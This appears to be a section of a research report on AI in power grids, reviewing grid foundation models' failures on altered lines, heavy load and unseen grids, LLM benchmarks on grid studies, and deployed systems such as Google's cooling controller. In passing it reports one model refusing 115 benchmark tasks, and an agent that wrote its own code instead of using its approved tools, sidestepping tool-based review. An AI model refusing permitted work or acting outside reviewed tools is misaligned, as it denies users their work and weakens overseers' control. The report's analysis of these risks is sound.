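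GENCO's developers, Puech and colleagues, also tested it on records from a working grid, Hydro-Québec's transmission network. The network has long corridors that connect power plants in the north with customers in the south, and the simplified version used in the test has about 1,200 buses. They measured how much power the predicted voltages left unaccounted for at each bus, which should be zero. On synthetic conditions for this grid, GENCO's average error was 1.1 megawatts, against 2.89 for the simpler DC method. They then fine-tuned GENCO on 15,000 real snapshots from 2024 and tested it on others. Its error was 3.36 megawatts, slightly worse than DC's 2.90. Pretraining clearly helped, since a model trained on the real snapshots alone had an error of 21 megawatts.

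GridSFM is a 15-million-parameter model intended as a shared "backbone" for each user to fine-tune. Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GridSFM*, report an average zero-shot error of 2.45% in generation cost, with no loss of accuracy on larger grids. The test was zero-shot only in a weak sense, because it used new operating conditions on the same 54 grids the model had trained on.

*LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several neural network designs and training methods. Pretraining on small grids reduced the training needed on a 500-bus grid by 84%, but reduced the final violations of physical limits by only 3%. Errors tended to be largest at the buses with the most connections, where a mistake could affect many lines. The paper recommends combining such models with safety checks designed for power systems.

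### Changing the lines of a familiar grid

Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, tested all three models on changed lines, heavier load and unseen grids. To test changed lines, they took grids of 118 and 2,000 buses that the models had been trained on and removed up to five lines or added one. They kept only cases in which the altered grid still had a valid solution and normal voltages.

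After the researchers fine-tuned GENCO on the 118-bus grid, removing lines increased its error near the change by a factor of up to 5.5, and adding a line increased it by a factor of up to 20. GENCO was still more accurate than DC in every case. Training on more solved cases from the original grid kept improving accuracy on that grid up to 250,000 cases, but accuracy on the altered grid stopped improving at 10,000.

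GridSFM's worst result concerned reactive power, the part of alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work but keeps voltages up. Each generator can supply or absorb only a limited amount of it. When Jolotia and Pareek added one short, heavily loaded line to the 2,000-bus grid, the average violation of these limits at the three nearest generators rose from 23% to 482% of the generators' permitted range. Real generators given such a plan would stop at their limits, and nearby voltages would drift from their intended values. The model's error in generation cost stayed at 1.1%, so checking only the cost would not have revealed the problem.

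The researchers also made selected lines longer, which imitates incorrect line data or a weak connection between regions. The fine-tuned GENCO was 7.6 times more accurate than DC at the original length, equal to it when the lines were about five times as long, and less than half as accurate at ten times. LUMINA does not receive line resistance or reactance as inputs, so its answer stayed the same while the correct answer changed. On the 118-bus grid, it was 5 times more accurate than DC at first, but 1.8 times less accurate when the lines were six times as long. GridSFM does receive these inputs, and its generator settings were at least as accurate as DC's at every length. But with lines eight times as long, exact software could not complete a power flow from 30% of its answers.

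### Why an extra line is harder than a missing one

Jolotia and Pareek explain the difference geometrically. The convex hull of a training set contains every weighted average of its examples. A case inside the hull lies between examples the model has seen, but the model has to extrapolate to cases outside it, which neural networks often do badly.

Suppose three identical lines connect two towns, and a model has trained on the intact grid and on grids with one line missing. If each line counts as one unit of strength, the training examples have strengths of 3 and 2. Averages of these can give any strength between 2 and 3. Developers could cover a strength of 1 by adding cases with two lines missing, but no set of outages can cover the strength of 4 that a fourth line would give, because outages only weaken a grid.

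The argument also covers longer lines. A line *m* times as long has 1/*m* of its original strength, so lengthening 12 lines takes away as much strength as removing 12(1 − 1/*m*) of them. If the training data include only single outages, the altered grid stays inside the hull only when

$$12\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m\le\frac{12}{11}\approx 1.09$$

Lines just 10% longer would therefore already require extrapolation.

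This explanation is helpful, but it doesn't prove that the models must fail. It uses the simplified DC equations, and Jolotia and Pareek accept that these only indicate how the full equations behave. GENCO's developers also varied line properties by up to 20% in training, which gives it a wider hull than the formula assumes. Models also need not fail badly outside the hull. Puech and colleagues trained GENCO on a synthetic Texas grid with at most two components missing, then tested it with up to 20 removed at random. With 20 missing, its median error was still 1.5 times lower than that of DC. Those outages were scattered across a 2,000-bus grid, whereas Jolotia and Pareek chose changes to heavily loaded lines and measured the error near those lines.

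If this argument is right, including stronger lines in the training data may help. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, training models on small grids and testing them on an unseen 500-bus grid. Randomly raising and lowering the electrical properties of lines during training improved one model's results by up to 54.6%, while extra random outages gave no consistent benefit. Training on three small grids together was about as good as training on the best one alone, and clearly worse than training on the 500-bus grid itself. The kind of variety in the training data seems to matter more than the number of grids.

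### Heavier load and unseen grids

As demand on a grid rises, voltages fall gently at first and then steeply, until the power flow equations have no solution. Jolotia and Pareek raised demand towards that limit to test GENCO, which was trained on loads up to about 1.25 times normal. Within that range, the fine-tuned model's predictions followed the true voltage at the weakest bus, but beyond it the predicted voltage fell much too slowly. At the limit, its errors were hundreds of times larger than at normal load. An operator who trusted these predictions could think voltages were acceptable when the grid was close to collapse. However, the limit on this small test grid was at least 2.45 times normal demand, which is an extreme overload.

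LUMINA's result is more worrying, because the 2,000-bus grid used to test it reaches its limit at only 1.31 times normal demand. LUMINA's error was 2.5 times smaller than DC's at normal load but 16 times larger at the limit. Once demand reached about 1.18 times normal, exact software could not complete a power flow from any of LUMINA's answers. GridSFM did much better on the same grid and remained more accurate than DC up to the limit. Its training data included loads up to 1.20 times normal, compared with 1.01 for LUMINA, so developers could probably reduce this weakness by choosing training data more carefully.

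Results were least predictable on the unseen grids. Jolotia and Pareek compared each unseen grid with a model's training grids on five properties: the number of buses, the ratio of resistance to reactance, the number of loops per bus, the distance of buses from a reference point, and how strongly small changes in power affect voltage angles. They called a grid "near" if all five were within the range of the training grids.

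LUMINA was 5 times more accurate than DC on a training grid but 17 times less accurate on a similar grid. Exact software could complete a power flow from only 22% of its answers for the similar grid. GridSFM roughly kept its accuracy on grids slightly outside its training range, but on the most distant grid its error was 10 times that of DC. Zero-shot GENCO was worse than DC on every grid, including one it had trained on. A utility therefore cannot tell whether a model will work just by checking that its grid resembles the training grids. It needs to test the model on solved cases from its own grid, which it would also need for fine-tuning.

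### What fine-tuning and exact solvers can repair

GENCO's developers, Puech and colleagues, call zero-shot use an open challenge and report a similar weakness. On an unseen 118-bus grid, the pretrained model's average error was 11.07 megawatts, against 2.30 for DC. Fine-tuning on 1,000 solved cases reduced it to 1.93, and 10,000 cases reduced it to 0.27. A model trained from scratch on the same 10,000 cases had an error of 0.92, so GENCO's pretraining on other grids improved its accuracy on this one.

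Bhan and colleagues used even fewer cases, fine-tuning GridSFM on 100 solved cases from an unseen 10,000-bus grid in less than 80 minutes on one graphics processor. Its answers then served as starting points for Ipopt, an exact solver that improves a first guess step by step. Before fine-tuning, Ipopt did not converge from any of the model's 100 test answers. After fine-tuning, it converged from all of them, and in the median case needed 3.3 times fewer steps than from a standard start. When a copy of GridSFM was trained without pretraining on 1,000 cases from the same grid, Ipopt converged from only 19 of its 100 test answers. This is strong evidence that pretraining transfers between grids. The benefit was uneven, though, and on an unseen 6,470-bus grid the fine-tuned model saved almost no steps.

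Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) got less encouraging results in an outside test, *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*. They ran an open release of GridSFM on synthetic versions of the Texas and South Carolina grids. After fine-tuning on 100 cases, the model's typical cost error for Texas was only 0.44%, but 24% of its answers overloaded at least one line, and the worst bus typically had 89 megawatts unaccounted for. For South Carolina, every answer overloaded a line, even after fine-tuning on 1,000 cases.

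When Ipopt started from the output of the version fine-tuned on 1,000 cases, it solved South Carolina cases 1.55 times faster and Texas cases 1.12 times faster, though the Texas gain was not statistically significant. Starting from a DC solution did about as well, at 1.48 and 1.17 times. Without fine-tuning, the model's output made the solver almost four times slower in South Carolina. These results are hard to compare directly with those of Bhan and colleagues, because Kemabonta and colleagues measured seconds instead of solver steps and seem to have used a different release and fine-tuning method. The two sets of results still suggest that a utility should measure the benefit on its own grid and include a DC start in the comparison.

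The best evidence that grid models can generalise broadly is in *A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the China Electric Power Research Institute. The researchers trained an encoder, a network that converts a grid into a standard internal description, on grids of up to 270 buses, then used it, without further training, on a grid of 70,000 buses. Separate networks used its descriptions to perform four tasks, including calculating power flow and predicting whether generators would stay synchronised after a fault. On the larger grid, the average error in voltage angle was only 0.108 degrees.

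Most of that precision came from conventional physics. The power flow network starts from a DC-style estimate and finishes with four rounds of correction, each equivalent to one step of a standard solver. When the researchers hid the voltage angles and tried to recover them from the encoder's description alone, the average error on the same grid was about 36 degrees. Huang and colleagues showed that a learned description can be useful across very different grids and several tasks, but their system relies on existing engineering equations for the part that must be exact.

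### Errors without a warning

A conventional solver repeats its calculation until the equations balance, and reports a failure if they do not. A grid foundation model returns an answer in one pass, whether or not the answer is valid. Jolotia and Pareek therefore describe its failures as silent. They tested GridSFM at 10% past the load limit, where no valid answer exists, and it still returned an answer every time. In 60% of those cases, exact software could complete a power flow calculation starting from that answer, although the result violated the generators' reactive power limits.

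Silent failure is a safety risk because contingency checks exist to find the few dangerous cases among thousands of harmless ones. Puech and colleagues propose that a model examine every case and that software send the suspicious ones to an exact solver. The software would look for broken limits and unaccounted-for power in the model's answer, which it can do without knowing the correct answer. This would catch many errors, but it may not always separate good answers from bad ones. When Jolotia and Pareek lengthened lines on the 118-bus grid, LUMINA's unaccounted-for power stayed at 136 megawatts while its generator settings went from much better than DC's to worse. A threshold on unaccounted-for power would therefore have either accepted all its answers or rejected them all.

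A model could also learn to give its own warning. The release of GridSFM that Kemabonta and colleagues tested has an output meant to flag cases with no feasible solution. At the standard threshold, it missed both of the Texas cases that exact solvers could not solve. Before fine-tuning, it flagged all 500 South Carolina cases, including the 488 that the solvers could solve. These results give no reason to rely on the output yet, though they are weak evidence because the two grids had only 14 unsolved cases in total.

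The danger depends on how the model's answer is used. If the answer is only a starting point for an exact solver, a bad one wastes time. In Kemabonta and colleagues' tests, whenever the solver converged from both a standard starting point and a suggested one, it reached the same cost. But if the answer determines which cases the exact solver checks, a bad one can exclude the outage that would start a cascade.

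Operators can prepare for some changes. A new power line takes years to build, so they have time to fine-tune a model before the line opens. Comparing hundreds of possible new lines is harder, because each one takes the model outside its training data, and solving cases for all of them would take up much of the computing time the model saves. In an emergency there is no time to fine-tune. The developers have published the weights of all three models, so many utilities could end up with the same weakness.

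### What it took to train one network on unrelated tasks

Models that predict poorly when a power line is added show little sign of generality beyond power grids. They have not learned a rule that holds on every network, as the equations in a conventional solver do. Poor extrapolation alone does not prove that they are narrow, because broadly capable systems also make odd mistakes. But these models also cannot read a sentence or operate a computer, and nothing in their training would reward them for learning to. Developers have so far made progress by adding grids, solved cases and physics, which has made the models better at grid calculations.

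Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, was a much broader attempt to build a general model. It was a single network of about 1.2 billion parameters, some 80 times as many as GridSFM, and with the same weights it could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its developers converted text, images, button presses and joint movements into one format and trained it on 604 tasks. Much of the data came from specialised agents that had already mastered a task, and Gato learned to imitate them. On most of the tasks it reached at least half of the expert's score. It often needed demonstrations to learn a new task, and its earlier training did not help it learn one unfamiliar Atari game.

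Later work found that a more effective way to gain breadth was to start with a model that already had general knowledge. For RT-2 in 2023, Google DeepMind took models trained on text and images from the web and trained them further on robot demonstrations, with the robot's movements written as text. The resulting system could follow instructions about objects that never appeared in the robot data. Gemini Robotics, in 2025, also started from a general-purpose model.

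## Tests of language models on infrastructure tasks

Large language models (LLMs) have the broad knowledge that grid foundation models lack, but grid work also requires exact numbers. Tests published in 2026 show that LLMs are unreliable when they work out those numbers in text and far better when they can run software. Even then, they can run the wrong calculation or misread the result.

### Answers without software

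*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten language models on 200 handwritten questions about power grids, without access to code, search or a solver. In results published in November, the models answered an average of 39% correctly. That average is a poor guide to leading systems, because seven of the ten were open models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 73.5%.

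As a group, the ten models did worst at checking operating limits. To pass, a model had to name every voltage, line or generator limit that the grid would break, and no others. The group passed 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 passed 62.5% of the time. Missing a broken limit is more dangerous than wrongly reporting one, because operators might believe that an unsafe grid is safe.

Some questions tested whether a model would accept a false premise. In one, a line has failed on a ten-bus grid, and an unreliable report suggests that one bus is cut off. The model must work out how much temporary generation that bus needs. The bus is still connected, but a model that doesn't check the network first could give a plausible figure anyway. GPT-5.4 passed 87.5% of the questions in this category.

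Other questions could not be answered. In one, the models were given the voltages at the two ends of a line, 1.00 and 1.01, and had to say which way the power flows. The direction depends on the voltage angles (θ in the line-flow formula), so the correct reply is that information is missing. The ten models were right on 78% of the answerable questions in this category but on 41% of the unanswerable ones. Chowdhury and colleagues did not tell the models that they could decline to answer, but a utility could easily tell them.

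### The same model with and without Python

The clearest evidence that software helps comes from Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*. They work for Grid Agents, whose own product was among the systems they tested. They took 519 tasks from eight existing test sets, on grids of 4 to 9,241 buses. GPT-6.1 sol attempted the tasks both alone, with the grid described in text, and inside Codex CLI, a program that lets the model write and run Python code.

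| Task, autumn 2026 | Number of tasks | GPT-6.1 sol alone | GPT-6.1 sol in Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow after stated changes in demand (PFBench) | 18 | 45.5% | 100% |
| Rebuilding a published state of a grid | 71 | 32.8% | 100% |
| Changing an optimisation problem to fit a written request (ProOPF) | 19 | 31.6% | 100% |
| Requests for studies in plain English | 352 | 42.9% | 94.9% |
| Average of all eight sets | 519 | 40.8% | 99.4% |

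Half of each score depends on evidence that the right calculation ran on the right version of the grid, so the scores are not simple success rates. GPT-6.1 sol got 48% of final answers right without tools. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 28.3% without tools, partly because it reached its length limit on 170 tasks and refused another 115.

The company's product scored 99.9%, but the company had an interest in the results and extended the product's tools when a test required a study they did not cover. This objection applies less to the comparison in the table, because neither system in it belongs to the company.

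Tasks on large grids remained harder than those on smaller ones. GPT-6.1 sol in Codex CLI passed 90 of the 109 tasks on grids of more than 2,000 buses, but operators' planning models can have tens of thousands of buses.

Huang and colleagues used only 19 of the 121 ProOPF test cases and added missing details to six of them, so their perfect score does not show that LLMs have mastered the full set. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) reported that leading LLMs scored below 30% on the full set, although such models exceeded 90% on older tests of optimisation. Some requests state a change directly, such as a 10% rise in demand at one bus. Others describe a heatwave that could make power lines sag, and the model must work out that the lines' limits should be lower.

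*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, June 2026) covers a wider range of engineering work, with 41 kinds of small task that include relay settings, fault currents and plans for restoring supply. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 0.973 out of 1 on the public versions of the tasks and 0.995 on newly generated ones. Four cheaper models scored between 0.44 and 0.93, depending partly on the program that ran them. GLM-4.6, for example, scored 0.78 in one program and 0.44 in another. A utility would therefore need to retest a language model if the vendor changed the software around it.

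The cheaper models' mistakes included battery schedules that broke charging limits and a fault current a thousand times too small. A circuit breaker chosen to match that current could not interrupt a real fault.

Three agents based on different language models also failed the same battery-scheduling task in the same way. This is only one task, but it suggests that buying models from several suppliers may not make their failures independent. Agreement between models can also be useful. On another task, all three agents contradicted the official answer, and Trashchenkov found that they were right and that the error was in his checking program.

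### Deciding what to check

In the tests described so far, the question mostly determined which calculation to run. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) left more of that decision to the agent. Its June test used a 39-bus grid with 46 lines and transformers that could fail, which gives 1,035 possible pairs of failures. An agent had to find the 20 most dangerous pairs but could run the exact calculation for only 80. A computer could check every pair on such a small grid, so the limit simulates the difficulty of searching a large one.

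| Method | Worst 20 pairs found, on average |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6 |
| Approximate formula for flows after an outage | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 |
| Simple rule: check pairs that already carry heavy loads | 10.4 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than the simple rule even though it could call a tool that ranked pairs by that rule. It could have matched the rule's score by checking the first 80 pairs on the list. Qwen3.5 appears to have followed the approximate formula instead, since its results were identical to the formula's. The arithmetic was exact in both cases, but the models were weak at choosing which pairs to check.

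The weaker agents also made procedural mistakes. Mistral Nemo stopped after an average of 28 checks, and Command-R found some dangerous pairs but submitted a final answer in only one of eight runs. None of the language models, including GPT-5.5, used the tool for adjusting generators to reduce the danger.

This trial used only eight variations of one grid, and GPT-5.5's results varied widely between them. In most runs, it found a pair of failures almost as severe as the worst pair. The later test by Huang and colleagues cannot show whether newer models are better at finding such pairs, because it covered only single failures.

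*PowerBench* (September 2026) found that several frontier LLMs did reasonably well on tasks about one device but struggled when they had to analyse several. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. Analysing several devices together matters most for cascading failures, where the danger comes from how pieces of equipment affect one another.

### Language models that plan and solvers that calculate

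Many developers now divide the work between an LLM and conventional software. An engineer makes a request in ordinary language. The LLM chooses a study and sets up the grid model for it, a solver does the calculation, and the LLM reads the results and writes a reply. In the Grid Agents product, solvers supply every number and people make the decisions.

This design removes most arithmetic errors, and it removes invented results if the LLM reports the solver's output faithfully. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.4 improved significantly when they gave it feedback from a power flow solver or verified information about the network.

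An LLM that uses a solver can still set up the problem incorrectly. For example, an engineer might ask whether the grid could survive losing line A while line B is out for maintenance. If the LLM leaves line B in service in the grid model, the solver will produce an exact answer for the wrong grid. It will give no warning, because the equations for that grid can still be solved.

A record of the LLM's actions can reveal such a mistake. Huang and colleagues checked whether each system had run the required type of study, made every stated change to the grid and changed nothing else. One of their checks, tried on 31 tasks, accepted every correct grid and rejected every grid that lacked a required change, except in two cases where the change made no difference to the limits. But this worked because the tasks specified the right grid in advance. An engineer's request in a real control room may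 be vague, and then the record shows what the LLM did but not whether that was what the engineer meant.

Approved tools provide less control than they seem to if an agent can also write code. One system in the same tests, Power-Agent, gave a coding agent written instructions and a set of tools built for grid tasks. It scored 99.4%, but on 473 of the 519 tasks it wrote its own code and never called those tools. A safety review that covered only the tools would have missed most of what the agent did. The bounded deployment that Thapa and colleagues recommend would have to restrict both the tools an agent may use and the code it may run.

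Tasks with many steps add further risk. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe an agent as a loop that observes, reasons, acts and updates its memory. An early error can affect every later round, and some actions cannot be undone. If several agents work together, one agent's mistake can become another's input. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend defining the conditions in which an agent is meant to work and having it switch to a safe fallback when those conditions aren't met.

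Specialised software can improve an LLM's decisions as well as its arithmetic. Huang and colleagues asked their agent to plan the new equipment a grid would need to connect a large project. For a 700-megawatt project on a 118-bus grid, the agent's plans cost an average of $395 million without an optimisation program and $166 million with one. Both approaches removed every overload the project caused.

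Systems that connect a solver to a language model are the clearest current example of specialised software gaining general ability from another program. The solver still does only one kind of calculation, but as soon as the two are connected, the language model enables the whole system to read regulations, interpret requests and write reports.

### Language models that help to train controllers

Another kind of hybrid uses a language model only while a specialised controller is learning. In March 2026, Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested one in the Grid2Op simulator (*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*). During training, the controller stores each situation it meets, the action it took and the reward. Every 200 steps, software selects actions that earned low rewards and describes them to a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, along with any overloaded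 lines and abnormal voltages. The language model proposes a different switching action, the simulator calculates its effect, and the controller learns from the new example as well as the old one.

| Controller on the 118-bus grid | Average survival | In hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 92 steps | 7.7 |
| With corrections from a physics-based rule | 69 steps | 5.8 |
| With an earlier LLM method, called ACE | 190 steps | 15.8 |
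| ACE with safety penalties | 271 steps | 22.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' full method | 357 steps | 29.8 |

The full method, which added an LLM and a network that learns to predict when safety limits will be broken, lasted almost four times as long as the ordinary controller. Zhang and colleagues did not test the safety network without an LLM, so their results cannot show how much each part contributed. The LLM probably helped, because replacing it with a physics-based rule in one version made survival worse. Their reported average of 1,028 steps on a 36-bus grid is hard to interpret because they say a test run there lasts 864 steps.

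Thirty hours is still weak for a grid controller. The rule-based program by Krame Kadurha and colleagues usually kept a simulated 118-bus grid running for a full week, though under different conditions.

*LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge. In its November study, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored a controller's hourly generator settings against written operating rules, and the score became part of the controller's reward. In a third version, a human expert corrected doubtful scores.

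| Share of operating limits broken | 30-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| With scores from the LLM | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| With the expert's corrections | 2.5% | 8.3% |

The LLM clearly helped on the small grid but made little difference on the larger one. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained with a single random seed and tested on ten simulated days.

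The LLM also sometimes underestimated how dangerous a situation was. This kind of error could be harder to find than a mistake in a reward formula. Engineers can check a formula for omissions, but to check an LLM's judgement they have to review its scores, as the expert did in the third version.

Neither of these controllers needs the language model after training. The model's general knowledge improved them, but they remain narrow systems that cannot read instructions or take on unrelated work.

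### Comparing the two kinds of AI

No published study seems to have given a learned specialised model and a language model the same grid task under the same conditions. Mylonas and colleagues came closest, but they compared LLMs with handwritten rules, not learned models. Huang and colleagues turned RL2Grid, the benchmark for reinforcement-learning controllers, into seven questions about outages, so scores on those questions cannot be compared with how long a controller keeps a grid running.

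The comparison has to rely on separate experiments that used different grids and different definitions of failure. In the table, "tested" means that experiments on grid tasks support the entry, and "argued" means that the entry relies on reasoning.

| Part of the risk profile | Specialised AI | LLMs and LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Tested: errors and simulated blackouts rise sharply in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. No yearly rate for real grids. | Tested: errors are common without tools and much rarer with them on small studies. No yearly rate for real grids. |
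| Size of harm | Argued: depends on the equipment the system controls and the stress on the grid. | Argued: the same limits apply on one grid, but people can also misuse LLMs against several sectors. |
| Speed | Tested: grid models answer many times faster than exact solvers. | Tested: systems with tools took a median of 14 to 22 seconds per task. |
| Detectability | Tested: grid models return invalid answers without a warning, and simple checks catch only some. | Partly tested: records of tool use reveal wrong studies when the right one is known. |
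| Reversibility | Argued: operators can disconnect a controller but may not be able to undo damage to equipment. | Argued: people can reject advice, but an agent with wide access may be harder to stop. |
| Cause | Tested: error and attack. Partly tested: faulty rewards, mainly outside the grid. | Tested: error. Argued: attack, misuse and the system's own goals in grid work. |

There is no experimental evidence on how large or reversible the harm from either kind of system would be, although these two factors matter most when comparing the worst plausible accidents. Grid2Op ends a run as soon as any customer loses power, and the LLM tests grade answers without tracking their effects on a grid.

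Researchers could test ordinary control decisions directly by running an LLM agent, a learned controller and a rule-based program through the same simulated weeks, with the same line failures and false measurements. This would be practical because Grid2Op allows five minutes for each decision, which is ample for an agent that needs less than half a minute per study.

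## What AI infrastructure operators have deployed and what authority it has

Most of the AI that infrastructure operators describe in public is advisory. It forecasts demand, looks for damaged equipment, predicts outages or helps to plan new connections, and a person decides how to act on the results. Operators also use closed-loop AI, which acts without a person approving each decision, but the best-documented example controls cooling in data centres.

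There is no complete list of the AI systems that infrastructure operators have deployed. ERCOT, which manages most of the Texas grid, cites a 2024 white paper by NERC, the body that sets North America's grid reliability standards, in describing adoption as ranging from minimal to full integration. PJM, which manages the grid in all or part of 13 US states, has run its own experiments with AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the technology has enormous potential, but that this potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

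A list of AI uses shows how many systems could cause trouble and what equipment they could affect. Estimating expected yearly harm also requires knowing how often systems fail and how much damage each failure causes, and operators publish much less about those.

### Forecasting in Texas and South Carolina

ERCOT, unusually, publishes error rates. The table shows its average forecast errors for batteries and for large flexible customers, which can cut their consumption at short notice. The figures are for what ERCOT calls a typical week.

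| Forecast | Whole week | 6 to 9 a.m. | 4 to 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy held in batteries | 6.2% (619 MWh) | 6.4% (631 MWh) | 4.3% (429 MWh) |
| Demand of large flexible customers | 6.6% (185 MW) | 4.8% (135 MW) | 16.0% (449 MW) |

The demand forecast is much less accurate in the late afternoon and early evening, when solar output falls and the grid often has less spare capacity. But an error of 449 megawatts is only about 0.3% of ERCOT's installed generating capacity, so reserves should normally cover it. ERCOT does not compare either forecaster with a simpler method, so the figures cannot be used to measure how much machine learning helps.

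Both forecasting systems are advisory. Staff read the forecasts in an internal web tool, and if the tool failed they would still have the live measurements that feed it.

Software retrains the models every day on the previous ten days of data. This lets them adjust quickly as new batteries connect, but ten days of mild weather include no data on ice storms. That may be why ERCOT adds a separate network for some extreme conditions. The models keep learning without becoming general, since they still predict only the same few quantities.

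Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is buying both kinds of AI from Google. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, the utility announced in September 2026 that it would use Google's WeatherNext 2, a specialised model that forecasts weather up to 15 days ahead, to improve its demand forecasts. Its finance chief said that an error of one degree can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that emergency power to cover a shortage can cost up to $100,000 an hour. She expects better forecasts to save millions of dollars a year, but the project is just starting and the utility has not yet measured the savings.

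Santee Cooper also plans to use Google's general-purpose AI agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously. It declined to say which processes, but said that people would remain responsible for managing risk. One known use is financial forecasting, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the agents will operate grid equipment or adjust the demand forecast. But a utility that already has both systems could connect them fairly easily.

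### Inspections, outages and grid connections

Other utilities use AI to decide where to send crews or where the grid has room for new customers. Utility Dive describes several such uses, and E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient* covers a monitoring programme in California. All the companies in the table supply electricity, and some also supply gas. The last column is an inference from how utilities normally work.

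| Operator | What the AI helps with | Likely fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Edison, New York City | Finding possible equipment faults, inspections and mapping | Scheduled inspections |
| New York Power Authority | Analysing drone data to find vegetation that needs cutting | Patrols by crews |
| PG&E, California | Forecasting fire risk from 1,600 weather stations | Public weather warnings |
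| National Grid, New York | Freeing up connection capacity for large customers, with a system called GridCARE | Conventional engineering studies |
| Exelon, five states and Washington, D.C. | Planning routes and connections, with a platform called Optioneer | Conventional planning |

These tools appear to be advisory, and most of their errors would take effect slowly. For example, a utility that can replace 100 transformers a year might use a model to rank 10,000 of them by risk of failure. If the model ranks a dangerous transformer 5,000th, no crew will visit it, and nobody will learn of the mistake until the transformer fails. People still formally decide which transformers to replace, but in practice they will rarely look beyond the top of the list.

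PG&E went bankrupt after its role in the Camp Fire of 2018, so its customers already faced a serious danger without AI. Besides the weather stations, its programme uses readings from 5.5 million meters and 600 infrared cameras that look for fires. Such a system can miss some fires and still reduce the total harm compared with older methods, provided that the company doesn't cut back its other precautions. E&E News reports that state regulators have resisted the programme because of its cost.

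In connection planning, engineers study whether the demand of a large new customer, such as a data centre, would overload the grid. If a model overestimates the spare capacity, lines could be more heavily loaded for years, making one failure more likely to cause others. However, engineers have months to check the model against exact software, and the check costs little compared with a new power line. Exelon's own investment fund has bought a stake in the company that makes Optioneer, which gives Exelon a reason to speak well of Optioneer.

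Some operators want to use AI to check their other software. ERCOT is developing a tool to find errors in electricity prices, most of which come from faulty data entering the dispatch software. Its existing checks follow fixed rules, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Early results suggest that the new tool finds the causes of errors faster. This specialised model would add a safeguard. If ERCOT kept the old checks, it would be no worse off when the model missed an error.

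### Systems that act without approval

Google's data centres provide the clearest example of closed-loop AI in a large industrial facility. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for the centres' cooling equipment. Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and in 2018 the companies announced that a new version was controlling the equipment directly. Other advisory systems might gain authority in a similar way, because when people accept nearly every recommendation, approving each one soon seems like a waste of time.

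Every five minutes, the controller collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software chooses the combination that should use the least energy within safety limits. It sends these settings from the cloud to the data centre, where the ordinary control system applies them.

Google and DeepMind restricted the controller in several ways:

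- The software estimates how confident the networks are in each prediction and discards actions with low confidence.
- It compares the remaining actions with safety limits that the data centre's operators wrote.
- The local control system then checks the instructions against its own limits, so a fault in the cloud software would not remove every safeguard.
- The controller works within a narrower range than it could, which gives up some energy savings for reliability.
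- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the equipment then returns to its conventional automatic rules.

Google reported that savings in cooling energy started at about 12% and rose to around 30% as the system collected more data. These are the company's own figures, measured against its past performance. If cooling took a tenth of a data centre's electricity, a 30% saving on cooling would reduce the total by 3%.

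This design closely matches the bounded deployment that Thapa and colleagues recommend for infrastructure, and shows that a company can routinely run a learned controller this way. The design would be harder to copy on a power grid. A local controller can reject a cooling instruction that would make the water too warm, because one temperature limit captures most of the danger. On a grid, a switching action may keep every line within its limits and still leave the network unable to survive the next lightning strike. Google also owns the whole cooling system, whereas a grid operator's mistake can spread to neighbouring grids.

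US grid operators also face a practical obstacle to using a controller like Google's, which runs in the cloud. ERCOT says NERC's security standards limit its use of cloud services and may need new definitions before ERCOT can use them for protected systems. ERCOT also has few staff trained in machine learning, and much of its data is incomplete or scattered. These constraints slow adoption, which gives engineers more time to find problems but may also delay useful tools.

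At least one grid control centre has installed a learned control system. The electricity company of Jiangsu province, in eastern China, installed a prototype that uses reinforcement learning to regulate voltages and reduce energy losses without overloading lines. Its developers trained it in simulation and planned to update it periodically. The prototype exchanges data with the control centre's main software every five minutes. This does not establish that it operates equipment on its own, because people could still be approving its suggestions.

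Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* that real-world use of deep reinforcement learning for grid voltage control "remains underexplored". Several of them work for ISO New England, the grid operator for that region of the United States, and would probably have known of any routine use nearby.

A learned system on the grid would have the least supervision in protective relays. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by a committee of protection engineers, classes two relevant uses as emerging. One uses neural networks to find faults that draw too little current for ordinary relays to detect, such as a broken line lying on dry ground. The other looks for early signs of voltage instability across a wide area.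 Operators could start by using either as an alarm and later, if they came to trust it, let it open breakers.

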